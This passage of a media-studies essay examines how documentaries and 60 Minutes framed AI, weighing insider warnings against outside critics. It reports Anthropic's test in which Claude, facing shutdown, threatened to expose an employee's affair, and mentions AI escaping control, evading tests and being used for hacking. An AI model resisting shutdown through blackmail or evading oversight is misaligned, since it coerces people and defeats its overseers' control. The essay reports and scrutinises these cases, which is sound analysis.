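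Kantayya also uses the imagery she warns about. A synthetic voice narrates parts of the film, greeting viewers with "Hello, world" and later calling itself an invisible gatekeeper. According to Actipedia's *Coded Bias*, about half of its lines are real transcripts from Tay and an actor reads the rest from a script, with HAL as the model. The voice ends by asking viewers to trust it. Shortly before that, a speaker tells the story of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 didn't pass on a false warning of American missiles, as an example of disobedience a machine wouldn't have shown. Even this film closes on what makes people human, the ending that anlen and Cizek were tired of by 2026.

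### The insiders in The Social Dilemma

Orlowski had made two documentaries about climate change, *Chasing Ice* and *Chasing Coral*. His next film began in conversations with a college friend, Tristan Harris, who had been a design ethicist at Google, concerned with how products influence their users. The film argues that social media companies earn money from advertising, so their programs learn to show people whatever keeps them looking. Outrage, conspiracy theories and worries about appearance hold attention well.

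Harris relates this to older fears about AI. He told Kantrowitz (2020), in *‘Social Dilemma’ Star Tristan Harris Responds to Criticisms of the Film*, that people in futurism and AI safety had been watching for the Singularity, when machines overtake human strengths, and had missed "the much earlier point when technology undermines human weaknesses". Kurzweil had also promised a threshold, but Harris describes one that he says people have already crossed. The reversal is clever, but nobody can plot Harris's threshold on a curve as Kurzweil plotted computing power, so viewers have to judge the claim from examples.

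For those examples, Orlowski interviewed people who had left Google, Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, including Justin Rosenstein, who helped create Facebook's "like" button, and Tim Kendall, the company's former director of monetisation. In Filmmaker's *Human Experience is the New Fossil Fuel*, Orlowski explained that former employees were freer to say what current employees and press officers would not. He thought the people who had designed the code or built the business model were among the most credible authorities on the consequences.

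He is partly right. Facebook's former head of growth reports that the way to keep new users for life was to connect them with seven people in ten days, a rule outsiders could only have guessed at. But having written the code doesn't qualify someone to say whether such rules made teenagers depressed or voters extreme.

One example of the gap is Harris's claim in *The Social Dilemma* that nobody got upset when bicycles appeared. Loeb, a historian of technology, answers in his long review *Flamethrowers and Fire Extinguishers* that plenty of people did, and that a graduate student could have caught the mistake.

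*The Social Dilemma* includes almost no opposing views. A critique from the Hoover Institution, a free-market research centre at Stanford, notes that the economist Kevin Murphy is the only person on screen who challenges the argument, and that the film doesn't say who he is. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Harris for the 80,000 Hours podcast, sympathised with the conclusions but thought the producers gave counterarguments too little room. In that interview, *Tristan Harris on the need to change the incentives of social media* (2020), Harris compared the film to *An Inconvenient Truth*, Al Gore's climate documentary, which got some timescales wrong but was right about the trend. That defence works only if the trend is well established, and researchers were still debating the trend for several of the harms. Harris's strongest evidence was an internal Facebook finding that 64 percent of the times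 people joined extremist groups, they did so because of the company's own recommendations. The finding doesn't show how many would have joined anyway.

### Three men in a control room

Between interviews, Orlowski tells a fictional story about a family with three teenagers. Ben, the middle child, can't leave his phone alone, drifts into a conspiratorial movement called the Extreme Center, and ends up in handcuffs at a rally with his sister. Loeb suspected that Orlowski invented the movement to avoid dealing with a real one.

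In *The Social Dilemma*, the algorithms in Ben's phone appear as three versions of the same man, who stand at a console and plot to keep Ben scrolling. One pursues engagement, one growth and one advertising. Vincent Kartheiser, who played an unpleasant advertising executive in *Mad Men*, plays all three. Orlowski told *Filmmaker* that he wanted to bring the algorithms to life and often referred to *Inside Out*, the Pixar film in which a girl's emotions are characters in her head.

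Irina Raicu, in *‘The Social Dilemma’ Is a Half-Missed Opportunity*, thought the film's worst decision was to portray the algorithm as three men. Raicu directs the internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center for Applied Ethics. She points out that the interviewees explain that an algorithm can do terrible damage without any ill intent and doesn't choose as a person does, while the film shows the men discussing whether to nudge a boy. Raicu feared that some viewers wouldn't realise the men represented software.

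A recommendation program estimates how likely a user is to click on or keep watching each item, and puts the likeliest at the top. It is designed to raise a number and has no opinion of a user like Ben, the teenager in The Social Dilemma. Viewers who understand this will want to change the number, or the business that depends on it, but viewers who remember the film's three schemers will look for a villain. The New Republic's reviewer noted that this helps the real designers of these systems, because the film's only villain is fictional even though the director interviewed some of those designers.

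Harris came closest to replying. He told Kantrowitz that the scenes were accurate about the companies' goals, since Facebook did have a growth team whose software worked out which friends would bring a user back. When Kantrowitz pressed him on the film's use of three men at a console, Harris called it "a fair critique" and added that he was a subject of the film, not its director. He also denied that the film blames a cabal of insiders, saying that the platforms have "a mind of their own" and have become a digital Frankenstein. Paine had also opened with *Frankenstein*, and both comparisons attribute a will to software.

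Raicu also objected to the editing. Harris was discussing deepfakes (convincing fabricated images and voices) in a talk when he said his most alarming line, that this is "checkmate on humanity", but Orlowski moved it to a passage about social media. Harris confirmed this and excused it as the kind of compression that films need.

### Who else could have spoken

In March 2020, six months before *The Social Dilemma* reached Netflix, the Irish technology writer Maria Farrell described the kind of person the film would feature. *The Prodigal Tech Bro* (2020) is about the executive who suddenly sees his old employer as toxic and reinvents himself as an expert on taming it. Farrell granted that these men are mostly thoughtful and mean well, but she asked why they receive scarce money and attention, and "the mantle of moral and expert authority."

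Farrell returned to the subject when the film came out, in *Story ate the world. I'm biting back* (2020). She pointed out that the son in the parable hits rock bottom in a pigsty and goes home expecting to be a servant, while the repentant executives never fall that far. She argued that focusing on them crowds out people who suffered from the technology or wrecked their careers by speaking up early, and narrows the range of solutions, because insiders tend to want gentle reform. The film supports her last point. The virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier, one of the most prominent critics in it, says he doesn't want to harm Google or Facebook, only to reform them.

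Loeb names scholars whom Orlowski could have interviewed, including Noble, Eubanks and Broussard. All three appear in *Coded Bias*, which premiered at the same festival in the same month as *The Social Dilemma*, so they were not hard to find and were willing to be filmed. A Slate review that Portside reprinted as *The Social Dilemma Fails to Tackle the Real Issues in Tech* adds that Black women had been warning about online abuse for years.

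The complaint can be overstated, since The Social Dilemma does include outsiders. Raicu lists several, including Shoshana Zuboff, who coined the term "surveillance capitalism", and the journalist Maria Ressa, and O'Neil is in both films. But the outsiders mostly supply context for Harris, who gets the personal story, the climactic speech and an animated sequence about his awakening at Google.

Harris acknowledged to Kantrowitz that researchers, especially women of colour, had been warning about these problems for a long time, and said the film's power came from insiders admitting them for the first time. A year later, according to the Center for Humane Technology's *Behind the Curtain on The Social Dilemma* (2021), Orlowski and his producer, Larissa Rhodes, said that if they were making the film at that point, they would include more researchers, activists and people whom social media had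 directly harmed. The same page recommends *Coded Bias*.

### The Center for Humane Technology

Harris co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that campaigns to change how technology companies make money. He had already appeared on television in "Brain Hacking", a 2017 segment of CBS's *60 Minutes*. According to the Center's *Awareness in Action*, the Center's collaboration with Orlowski dates to 2018, and the film features the Center's "core analysis". The New Republic's reviewer thought the film sometimes resembled an elaborate commercial for the Center.

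This partnership differed from Google's with Greg Kohs because the Center was promoting an argument, not a product. It still affected who spoke in the film and how the film ended. Many of the other interviewees are in the audience for Harris's climactic speech, and his answer is "humane technology", the Center's own phrase. Soon after the release, the Center emailed Farrell to encourage her to use its discussion guide or hold a viewing party. Harris was still working with film-makers in 2026, when he appeared in *The AI Doc*.

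During the credits of *The Social Dilemma*, the interviewees advise viewers to turn off notifications, ignore recommended videos and keep phones out of the bedroom. The New Republic's reviewer treated these tips as the film's entire solution and found them weak. Raicu disagreed, and I think the film supports her, because several interviewees call for regulation and the tips are what they do in the meantime. But Orlowski put the tips last, and viewers can follow them that evening, while he names no law they could support.

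Netflix, which distributed *The Social Dilemma*, has its own recommendation system. Pixel Envy's *‘The Social Dilemma’ Dilemma* quotes the technology blogger Mike Masnick's observation that the film never mentions it. Loeb describes finishing the film and seeing Netflix request a thumbs up or down before playing something else.

### How many watched, and what changed

Netflix reported that 38 million households watched *The Social Dilemma* in its first 28 days. The Independent's *American Murder, Enola Holmes, and more* ranks it second among the service's documentaries, behind a true-crime film with 52 million. According to FlixPatrol's *What are the most-watched Netflix movies and TV shows*, Netflix had lowered its threshold for counting a household in December 2019, from watching at least 70 percent of a film to watching two minutes. The old threshold would have required 66 minutes of this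 94-minute film.

The larger figure, 100 million people, comes from the Center, which does not explain how it was calculated. The Center was already using it in November 2021 and still gave "100+ million" in 2025, so either very few people first watched the film in those four years or nobody updated the estimate. The estimate may be based only on Netflix's figure of 38 million households, since two or three viewers in each would come to about 100 million. The Center also credits the film with helping to prompt lawsuits and school rules, but a large audience does not prove that it did.

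There is little evidence about what viewers took from either film. *Algorithmic Injustice or Acceptable Imperilment* (2022), a thesis from Radboud University in the Netherlands, combines an analysis of *Coded Bias* with interviews of people who had and hadn't seen it. The viewers said the film had changed how they understood algorithmic bias, though in ways that varied with their background and prior knowledge. Some connected it with things they had come across elsewhere, and some criticised it. The thesis concludes that the film raised awareness "to some extent, at least temporarily".

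Interviews can show which parts of a film stayed with viewers and what they did with the information, but they are a poor measure of how much the film changed them. These viewers were recalling their earlier opinions for a researcher who was plainly interested in algorithmic bias. Comparing them with non-viewers is of limited help, because people who choose a documentary about biased software probably already knew or cared more about the subject.

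A much cruder survey on PBS's website shows how little some audiences had heard about the problem. In *“Coded Bias” Asks*, Christina Sturdivant Sani (2021) asked about twenty friends and relatives about facial recognition. Roughly nine in ten were Black, but only a tenth worried that the technology might not work for every skin tone and face. Sturdivant Sani called the poll unscientific, and it can't measure the film's effect because she didn't ask whether people had watched *Coded Bias*.

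## 60 Minutes and television news after ChatGPT

The executives in *The Social Dilemma* spoke against their companies after leaving them. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, American television news increasingly interviewed people who warned about AI while still running the companies that built it. *60 Minutes*, the weekly CBS programme, is a good example because its correspondents covered AI repeatedly.

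A *60 Minutes* report is much shorter than a documentary. *What's next for AI at DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence lab* (April 2025) lasted 14 minutes. The correspondent asks the questions on camera, so viewers can see whether anyone presses the guest. Many people watch the programme out of habit, so it probably reaches viewers who would not choose a film about AI.

Four reports between 2023 and 2025 focused on people who had built the technology. The table's entries for the two 2025 reports are based on the articles that CBS published alongside them.

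| Subject and air date | Correspondent | Who speaks | Outside critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 16 April 2023 | Scott Pelley | Sundar Pichai, James Manyika, Sissie Hsiao, Demis Hassabis, Raia Hadsell and Vincent Vanhoucke, all of Google | None named |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 8 October 2023 | Pelley | Hinton, who had recently left Google | None |
| DeepMind, 20 April 2025 | Pelley | Hassabis | None |
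| Anthropic, 16 November 2025 | Anderson Cooper | Dario Amodei, Logan Graham, Joshua Batson and Amanda Askell, all of Anthropic | None named |

### Google in April 2023

Google had a reason to give CBS access, since Microsoft had linked its search engine to a chatbot that February and Google had just released its own chatbot, Bard. Fordyce and Murray (2023), in *CEO Sundar Pichai uses Google’s PR offensive to highlight Bard’s flaws*, saw the chief executive's interview as part of a publicity campaign that, unusually, drew attention to the product's faults.

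Pelley's introduction was more excited than anything Pichai said. In CBS News' transcript, *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?* (2023), he told viewers that "a machine taught itself how to speak to humans like a peer". He gave Bard a six-word story about unworn baby shoes, often attributed to Hemingway, and asked it to finish the story. Five seconds later he was reading Bard's version, which described infertility, a miscarriage and a stranger's grief, and he said, "I am rarely speechless."

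In Entman's terms, the problem was that technology moves faster than institutions, nobody in particular had caused this, and the remedy was for society to adapt. Pichai added that adapting would take regulation, laws against abuse and international treaties, and that such things were "not for a company to decide".

Pelley asked some hard questions. When Pichai admitted that nobody fully understands why these systems produce what they do, Pelley asked why Google had "turned it loose on society". Pichai replied that we don't fully understand the human mind either. That is a weak answer, since people have thousands of years of experience with other minds, and no single person talks to millions of strangers at once. Pelley went back to asking about Bard's short story. He also asked both Pichai and Hassabis whether society could keep up. Pichai saw "a mismatch" and Hassabis thought our species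 was "infinitely adaptable", but nobody pointed out that two leaders of the same company had disagreed.

The best reporting in the broadcast was a simple check of Bard's book recommendations. Manyika asked Bard about inflation, and it wrote a short essay and recommended five books. When the CBS team looked them up days later, none existed. Pichai conceded that every company's models make things up in this way.

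Pelley gave critics one sentence, saying they thought the rush to AI was too fast. He also placed Google "somewhere in the optimistic middle" of a debate between people who hope AI will save humanity and people who predict doom. Nobody from either end appeared, so viewers had to take this on trust. Framing the debate this way also leaves out people like Joy Buolamwini, whose objections in *Coded Bias* concern who controls the software and whom it harms, and don't depend on whether AI will eventually save or destroy us.

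### The Bengali claim

In the most disputed passage, only a few lines long, Pelley explained emergent properties, meaning skills that AI systems pick up unexpectedly. His example was a Google program that adapted on its own after someone prompted it in "the language of Bangladesh, which it was not trained to know". Manyika then said that with very little prompting in Bengali, the program could "translate all of Bengali".

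Margaret Mitchell, a former Google researcher, answered on Twitter that the model had not learned Bengali on its own, as Analytics India Magazine's *Did Google Bard Really Learn Bengali On its Own?* reported. She cited Google's 2022 paper on PaLM, the language model that Manyika was describing. The paper lists Bengali as 0.026 percent of the training text. PaLM learned from 780 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so even that small share comes to about 200 million tokens of Bengali, or hundreds of novels' worth.

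Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, argued that if a company keeps people ignorant of what went into a system, what comes out will naturally look surprising. Her objection applies to the whole idea of emergence as television presented it, because viewers can't tell whether a skill was unexpected or came from training the company hasn't disclosed.

A Google spokesperson told BuzzFeed News that PaLM had learned to complete sentences in many languages, including Bengali, but that nobody had trained it to translate. Google was defending a narrower and more interesting claim, that a program can learn to translate from reading alone, while conceding that the sentence viewers heard was false. Even the narrower claim looked less impressive a month after the broadcast, when the Google researchers Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) reported in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*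 that PaLM's training text happened to contain more than 30 million pairs of translated passages, in at least 44 languages.

Pelley made the false statement in his narration, and CBS's transcript still includes it. Manyika's words were vague enough to be consistent with the paper, but he didn't correct the impression they left. AIwire's *Sundar Pichai Interview Stokes Debate on True Capabilities of AI Chatbots* (2023) said viewers might think AI models were now learning and thinking by themselves. The CBS team had looked up five books Bard named and found that none existed. They should have checked the Bengali claim too, or done one interview with someone like Mitchell.

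### Hinton leaves Google

Geoffrey Hinton, a British computer scientist, did much of the early work on neural networks, the software behind modern AI. On 25 March 2023, while he was still working for Google, CBS interviewed him as a pioneer about the past, present and future of the field (CBS, 2023). In early May he left Google so that he could talk about the dangers of AI (CBS News, *"Godfather of artificial intelligence" leaves Google*, 2023). By October he was the only guest in a *60 Minutes* report on whether machines might take over.

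Hinton was a kind of critic that earlier broadcasters had never had. He had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for the methods he was now worried about, and he no longer had an employer to please. Hugo de Garis had little fame, Elon Musk had rival companies, and Weizenbaum had criticised a branch of computing that he hadn't led. The University of Toronto's *Humanity is at a ‘turning point’ with AI* dates Hinton's decision to warn about AI to that same year, so the public came to know him as a scientist and as a critic at almost the same time.

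The report reused earlier material on Google. In April, Pelley had filmed small robots playing football at DeepMind, in a scene that was mostly fun. He now showed them again to explain how a machine teaches itself in ways that its makers can't fully follow. The report also repeated Bard's story about the baby shoes. *60 Minutes* came close to making a hopeful story and a frightening one from the same film.

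In April, Manyika had explained that Bard merely predicts the next word, and said of its apparent mind, "There's nobody there." In October, according to CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks* (2023), Hinton called it "crazy" to conclude that such systems aren't intelligent, because predicting the next word really well requires understanding the sentence. These positions are partly compatible, since a program could understand a sentence without there being anybody inside it, and Hinton also thought the systems probably had little self-awareness yet. But he also told Pelley that they have experiences in the same sense as people do, which Manyika would presumably have disputed. Because the interviews aired six months apart, viewers did not hear the two views side by side.

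Hinton used a riddle to demonstrate understanding in GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The rooms in his house are white, blue or yellow, yellow paint fades to white within a year, and he wants every room white in two years. GPT-4's answer was to repaint the blue rooms and leave the yellow ones, with a warning that painting the yellow ones might leave mismatched shades, which Hinton hadn't thought of. One riddle can't rule out that similar puzzles were in the model's training data, but Hinton's forecast that such systems might reason better than people within five years looks much less rash now than it did in 2023.

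Pelley also asked the two questions that a sceptical viewer would ask. When he asked why people couldn't turn the machines off, Hinton answered that they would be very good at persuading people, having read every novel and all of Machiavelli. When he asked why they would want to take over, Hinton said, "I'm not saying it will happen," and added that it wasn't clear that people could stop them from ever wanting to. He didn't explain why they might want to. Chris Paine's film had explained this in about a minute, with Russell's cancer machine and Musk's anthill. Pelley's report gives no cause for a takeover, so it does little to change the minds of viewers who think the idea comes from the movies.

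Pelley showed a photograph of the three Turing Award winners and pointed out Yann LeCun, who would have been an obvious person to argue with Hinton. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had told reporters that June that fears of AI taking over the world were ridiculous. The third winner, Yoshua Bengio, broadly agreed with Hinton. The producers could have shown that the three were split two to one, without having to look for a contrarian elsewhere.

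In *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?*, Marcus wrote a rebuttal by inserting his own lines into the CBS transcript, as if he had been in the room. He thought Hinton was wrong about some of the science but right about what was at stake, and called him brave for speaking out. His view would have been valuable on air. Nearly every programme since *Human v2.0* had assumed that being impressed by AI and being afraid of it go together, but Marcus, a cognitive scientist, doubted that chatbots understand anything and still worried about them.

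### Hassabis and Amodei

Pelley returned to DeepMind in April 2025, after Hassabis had won his Nobel Prize. A passage of the transcript reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation introduces him as "a genius who may hold the cards of our future". In CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary*, Hassabis puts AGI five to ten years away and says the end of disease may be within reach in the next decade. He also predicts "radical abundance", an end to scarcity. Kurzweil had made similar promises, but Hassabis could cite the protein structures that are central to *The Thinking Game*.

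60 Minutes made one good choice when it tested Astra, a DeepMind assistant that can see through a camera. It showed Astra paintings that CBS had picked, so Google couldn't prepare the answers. Astra identified them and made up a story about the lonely woman in Edward Hopper's *Automat*, "perhaps named Eleanor".

Hassabis also feared that criminals or hostile states would misuse AI and that people might fail to keep control of more independent systems. He said the leading companies and countries would have to coordinate on safety limits. He runs one of those companies, so he was a good person to ask what DeepMind would give up and for whose benefit.

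Anderson Cooper's visit to Anthropic that November focused more on the company's warnings. Dario Amodei, its CEO, had left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021 with six colleagues, including his sister Daniela. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, he says that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, but that it might also help cure most cancers and double the human lifespan.

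Cooper asked the sharpest question in any of the four reports when he said to Amodei, "Who elected you and Sam Altman?" Amodei answered, "No one. Honestly, no one." *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’* (Rogelberg, 2025) centers on this exchange, in which Amodei argued for more regulation and for fewer decisions by people like himself. Cooper also raised the charge that Anthropic's caution is "safety theater". Amodei replied that some of his claims "just can be verified now" and that others would depend on the future. That was a fair answer, but Anthropic's own staff did the verifying on screen.

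The main scene was an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers put its model, Claude, in charge of email at an invented company. Claude learned that a shutdown was coming, that only an employee called Kyle could prevent it, and that Kyle was having an affair. It threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. The researchers had deliberately left it few options. Batson's team, which studies patterns of activity inside the model, labelled one pattern "panic", although according to the same article Claude has no thoughts or feelings. Anthropic said that nearly all the popular models it tested from other companies also used blackmail, and that Claude stopped after the company made changes.

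The article relies on Anthropic's account of both the blackmail test and the hackers, apparently backed by China, whose use of Claude the company had reported the week before. In both cases Anthropic had investigated its own model and was the only source. An outside researcher could have asked how "panic" got its name, how often the blackmail occurred in less contrived situations, and whether Claude had stopped blackmailing people or had learned to recognise the test.

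The leading guests in all four reports asked for some kind of government action, but none of the reports featured a legislator or regulator.

### How one guest came to play both parts

In the BBC's 2006 documentary *Human v2.0*, Ray Kurzweil spoke about the promise of the future and Hugo de Garis about its dangers. In a 2025 *60 Minutes* interview with Anderson Cooper, Dario Amodei described both.

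Several developments allowed producers to get both demonstrations of AI and warnings about it from the same companies. ChatGPT moved the subject from forecasts to products, and only a handful of companies had the most advanced ones. Those companies could also offer robots, test scenes and articulate scientists in one building. Some of the people worried about AI had joined the laboratories or founded their own, believing that careful people should be at the front of the field. In May 2023 Hinton, Hassabis, Amodei and Altman all signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

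Like de Garis, a guest who is both a builder and a critic of AI is a weak opponent because he accepts the forecast. Amodei can be frank about the dangers of powerful AI, but he is unlikely to argue that it isn't coming or that his company shouldn't build it.

### September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026 and wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Good Morning America's *Insiders' new AI warning* (2026) covered the story in 91 seconds and paired Coxon with OpenAI's chief scientist, who was also urging caution.

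CBS turned to the executives. In CBS News' *"For too long the industry lied" about AI risks* (2026), broadcast on *Sunday Morning* five days after the resignation, Amodei said, "We need to slow down." Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies run on, disagreed. According to CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* (2026), he called such predictions irresponsible and unscientific. Viewers at last heard a disagreement, but both men had large financial interests in the issue.

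*Sunday Morning* did better on 27 September. CBS News' *AI risks* (2026) describes its report, in which David Pogue interviewed three worried researchers, Hinton, Daniel Kokotajlo and Alex Turner. He then asked a sceptic, Andrew Ng, whether to take their warnings seriously. Paine had passed over Ng for that role in 2018, though Ng too is a former Google insider.

*60 Minutes* returned to AI on 4 October 2026 with a report on Americans whom companies pay to teach AI the skills of their own careers. According to CBS News' *Artificial intelligence and the future of work* (2026), the report opens with a computer-generated copy of the correspondent Jon Wertheim, which asks whether AI will end civilisation and, as a "more immediate question", whether it will take people's jobs. The real Wertheim then walks on and reveals the copy. In 2023, by contrast, Pelley had closed the Google report by assuring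 viewers that people had made all of it.

### What an insider's warning is worth

The best argument for putting insiders on television is that they have seen more. Laboratories test models for months before the public can use them. Viewers know about the blackmail experiment and the hackers who used Claude because Anthropic investigated and published its findings. A professor with access only to the finished product would have learned about neither. Hinton and Coxon also gave up jobs to speak. PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026) quotes Coxon's post, in which he wrote that the warnings are "not a marketing stunt" and that executives tone them down for the press while admitting to more fear in private. If he is right, television audiences have heard a milder version of what executives believe. Events have also supported some of the warnings.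 Hinton told Pelley in 2023 that systems might escape control by writing and running their own code, and by the time Coxon resigned, AI agents had broken into the systems of real companies.

The opposite view is that the warnings sell the product. Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, calls such warnings "doom trolling" in PBS's *Doom Trolling* (2026). Investors worry less about this year's revenue if they believe a company may be building the most powerful tool in history, and engineers who share that belief want to work there. Frightened politicians may write rules that large companies can afford to follow and small rivals can't, known as regulatory capture. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, makes the same accusation against Anthropic.

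Newport also objected to the timing of executives' warnings. He said that they softened their predictions of mass unemployment around the time OpenAI and Anthropic began talking to bankers about selling shares, then switched to warning about AI that improves itself. Anthropic described its Mythos model as too dangerous to release, and about six weeks later began selling a version with added safeguards. Newport's deeper objection is that AI executives talk like virologists watching an epidemic, when they are manufacturers who decide what to make. People would not praise a carmaker's candour and then buy its next model if it warned that the car might kill everyone.

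Newport's general point is stronger than some of his details. He said that Mythos was no revolutionary jump in hacking ability, but Epoch AI (2026), in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of trend, although the gain in finding flaws was unclear. He also treats both the retreat from one warning and the arrival of the next as signs of salesmanship, so it is hard to say what an honest executive could do to look honest. Newport doubts there is a master plan, and thinks people in Silicon Valley have talked like this among themselves for so long that they no longer notice how it sounds.

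That explanation allows the warnings to be both sincere and profitable, and I think it is the most plausible one. People who believe that AI will transform or end the world are more likely to join these companies, and the belief is good for business, so insiders have little reason to test it hard. When the presenter Geoff Bennett asked about motive on PBS News Hour, the Wall Street Journal reporter Amrith Ramkumar replied that Coxon had left and so had nothing obvious to gain. That argument doesn't apply to the executives who stayed. Amodei's plea to slow down could come from fear or from a wish to protect his company's lead. When Amodei and Huang argued over Amodei's motives, Fortune (2025) described Silicon Valley as split into an Anthropic camp and an Nvidia camp, which left out people with opinions who work for neither company.

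A forecaster's motives can't show whether the forecast is right. A drug company may run an excellent trial of its own pill, but regulators will still want to see the data. Television's equivalent would be an outside guest who has tested an AI company's models and can say which of the company's claims are accurate.

### Counting who speaks

The table near the start of this section shows that eleven people made twelve appearances in the four reports, since Hassabis was in two. Eleven of the appearances were by people who worked for the company being featured, and the other was by Hinton, who had left Google five months earlier. The sample is tiny, and reports about AI's builders were bound to feature them heavily. But a profile can include outsiders, and NOVA had interviewed several for its programme about Watson.

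Newspapers also rely on industry, though less heavily. In *An Industry-Led Debate*, Brennen, Howard and Nielsen (2018) examined 760 articles about AI from six British news outlets. A third of the sources came from industry, nearly twice as many as from universities, and almost 60 percent of the articles were prompted by a company's product or announcement. That was before ChatGPT, when coverage tended to focus on new gadgets.

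More recently, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) found that elite American newspapers covered AI with more caution than hype. Cautious coverage can still rely heavily on AI companies as sources. Cooper's report on Anthropic is cautious almost throughout, but it quotes only Anthropic employees. Looking at tone or sources alone would miss this distinctive combination, which is a good reason to study voices and frames together, as Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025) did.

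These studies mostly cover the press, so their results may not carry over to television. A newspaper reporter can phone a critic and add two sentences in an afternoon, while a television producer has to find and film one, then cut something else to make room. A study of television would also need different measures, such as seconds of speech, who answers whom and who speaks last. By those measures, the unnamed critics in the Google report got a few seconds and no reply, and Pichai spoke immediately after them.

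*60 Minutes* turned to AI companies for stories about the future, but it interviewed independent experts for a story about harm. A listing on CBS News' *Could your future coworker be an AI-powered humanoid?* describes an episode from around the end of 2025 in which researchers warned that chatbots can harm children.

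## The AI Doc and Ghost in the Machine: the documentaries of 2026

The Sundance film festival showed two feature-length documentaries about AI on consecutive days in January 2026. In *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell featured both the kind of company heads who appear on *60 Minutes* and people who expect AI to wipe out humanity. Valerie Veatch left the companies out of *Ghost in the Machine* and mostly interviewed historians, philosophers and other scholars. Emily Bender, the linguist who had criticised CBS's claim about Bengali, appears in both films and has published her opinion of each.

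### How The AI Doc began

Daniel Kwan and Jonathan Wang, two of the film's five producers, had made *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, which won seven Oscars in March 2023. In *The Human Beings Who Made The AI Doc*, an interview published by the distributor, Focus Features, Kwan recalls that "a couple of guys from Silicon Valley" got in touch a week after the ceremony to ask what he knew about AI. The producers make clear in the Center for Humane Technology's *A Conversation with the Team Behind "The AI Doc"* that these were the center's Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin. Wang, already a fan, had listened to hundreds of hours of their podcast.

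Harris and Raskin had just begun giving a talk called *The AI Dilemma*. Its most repeated line was that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction from a failure to control AI. The line came from a survey question about extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, which fewer than 200 people had answered. Kwan sent the talk to his friend Ted Tremper, who had worked in comedy and journalism and also became a producer. Tremper remembers Kwan explaining that social media companies had competed for people's attention and that AI companies would compete for intimacy with them.

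Harris and Raskin wanted an AI equivalent of *The Day After*, the 1983 television film about nuclear war. Kwan thought film-makers had an easier job with nuclear war because it has one obvious worst case, whereas AI affects so many parts of life that "you could make a million movies". The producers decided to tell one story, about an expectant father.

That man was Roher, who had just won an Oscar for *Navalny*. According to *"The AI Doc" Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer* (Silverstein, 2026), he swore and refused when the producers first asked him. He and his co-director, Tyrell, were both expecting babies, and their sons were born a week apart. On screen, Roher tells Sam Altman that the project started when he was playing with an image generator and felt both impressed and terrified. His fear may well have been real, but he leaves out that two campaigners had already persuaded the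 producers that the public needed a film.

The producers hoped to finish in about nine months but took two and a half years. Tremper did background interviews with more than a hundred people and found confidential sources at every major laboratory. The crew then filmed over 40 people, which produced 3,300 pages of transcripts. At 250 words a page, that is about 825,000 words. A 104-minute film has room for roughly 16,000 words of continuous speech, so the film-makers used at most 2 percent of what their interviewees told them.

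### The film, part by part

Tremper, Bender and Zvi Mowshowitz, who all know the film well, give broadly the same account of its running order. Mowshowitz is a blogger who writes about AI and thinks the risk of extinction is serious.

| Part | Main speakers | What viewers hear |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Roher and many experts | Attempts to say what AI is and how it works |
| Warnings of extinction | Eliezer Yudkowsky, Connor Leahy, Jeffrey Ladish, Ajeya Cotra | More capable machines could push people aside |
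| Optimists | Peter Diamandis, Guillaume Verdon, Daniela Amodei | Technology has made life better and AI will too |
| Present harms | Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru | Deepfakes, inequality, lost jobs, water and power |
| The race | Tristan Harris, Connor Leahy, Demis Hassabis | Full speed and a complete stop both look bad |
| Company heads | Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis | The danger is real and companies need help from governments |
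| Ending | Harris and others | People can still change course, and should act |

Ladish, who runs the AI testing organisation Palisade Research, repeats the warning that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to seek power, along with the anthill comparison that Musk made in Paine's film. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says that people who share a planet with much smarter beings that want other things should expect it to go badly for them. Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, thinks that making something smarter than ourselves is obviously unsafe and that the point needs no further argument.

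In *Movie Review*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought these arguments were strong enough, but he couldn't remember hearing the word "alignment", the usual name for the problem of getting an AI to want what its makers intend. A viewer who accepts the anthill comparison may still wonder why engineers don't build a machine that likes ants. Developers train these systems by rewarding behaviour, and a system can behave well in training without having the aims its developers hoped for. Without this explanation, the warning depends on assuming that the machine's goals will be alien.

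Roher goes home and tells all this to his pregnant wife, the film-maker Caroline Lindy, who sends him out to find hope. Diamandis, who founded the XPRIZE competitions, points to the good technology has done throughout history. Verdon, a physicist who posts online as Beff Jezos and leads an accelerationist movement, promises that the future will be awesome and treats fear as a normal reaction to anything new. One speaker argues that without AGI, humanity might not survive a threat such as an asteroid strike.

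Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, appears among these optimists, and her brother Dario appears later among the company heads. She speaks almost entirely about the benefits, while he says government help with safety is needed. Anthropic therefore contributes to both the hope and the worry, much as Dario had done by himself on *60 Minutes*.

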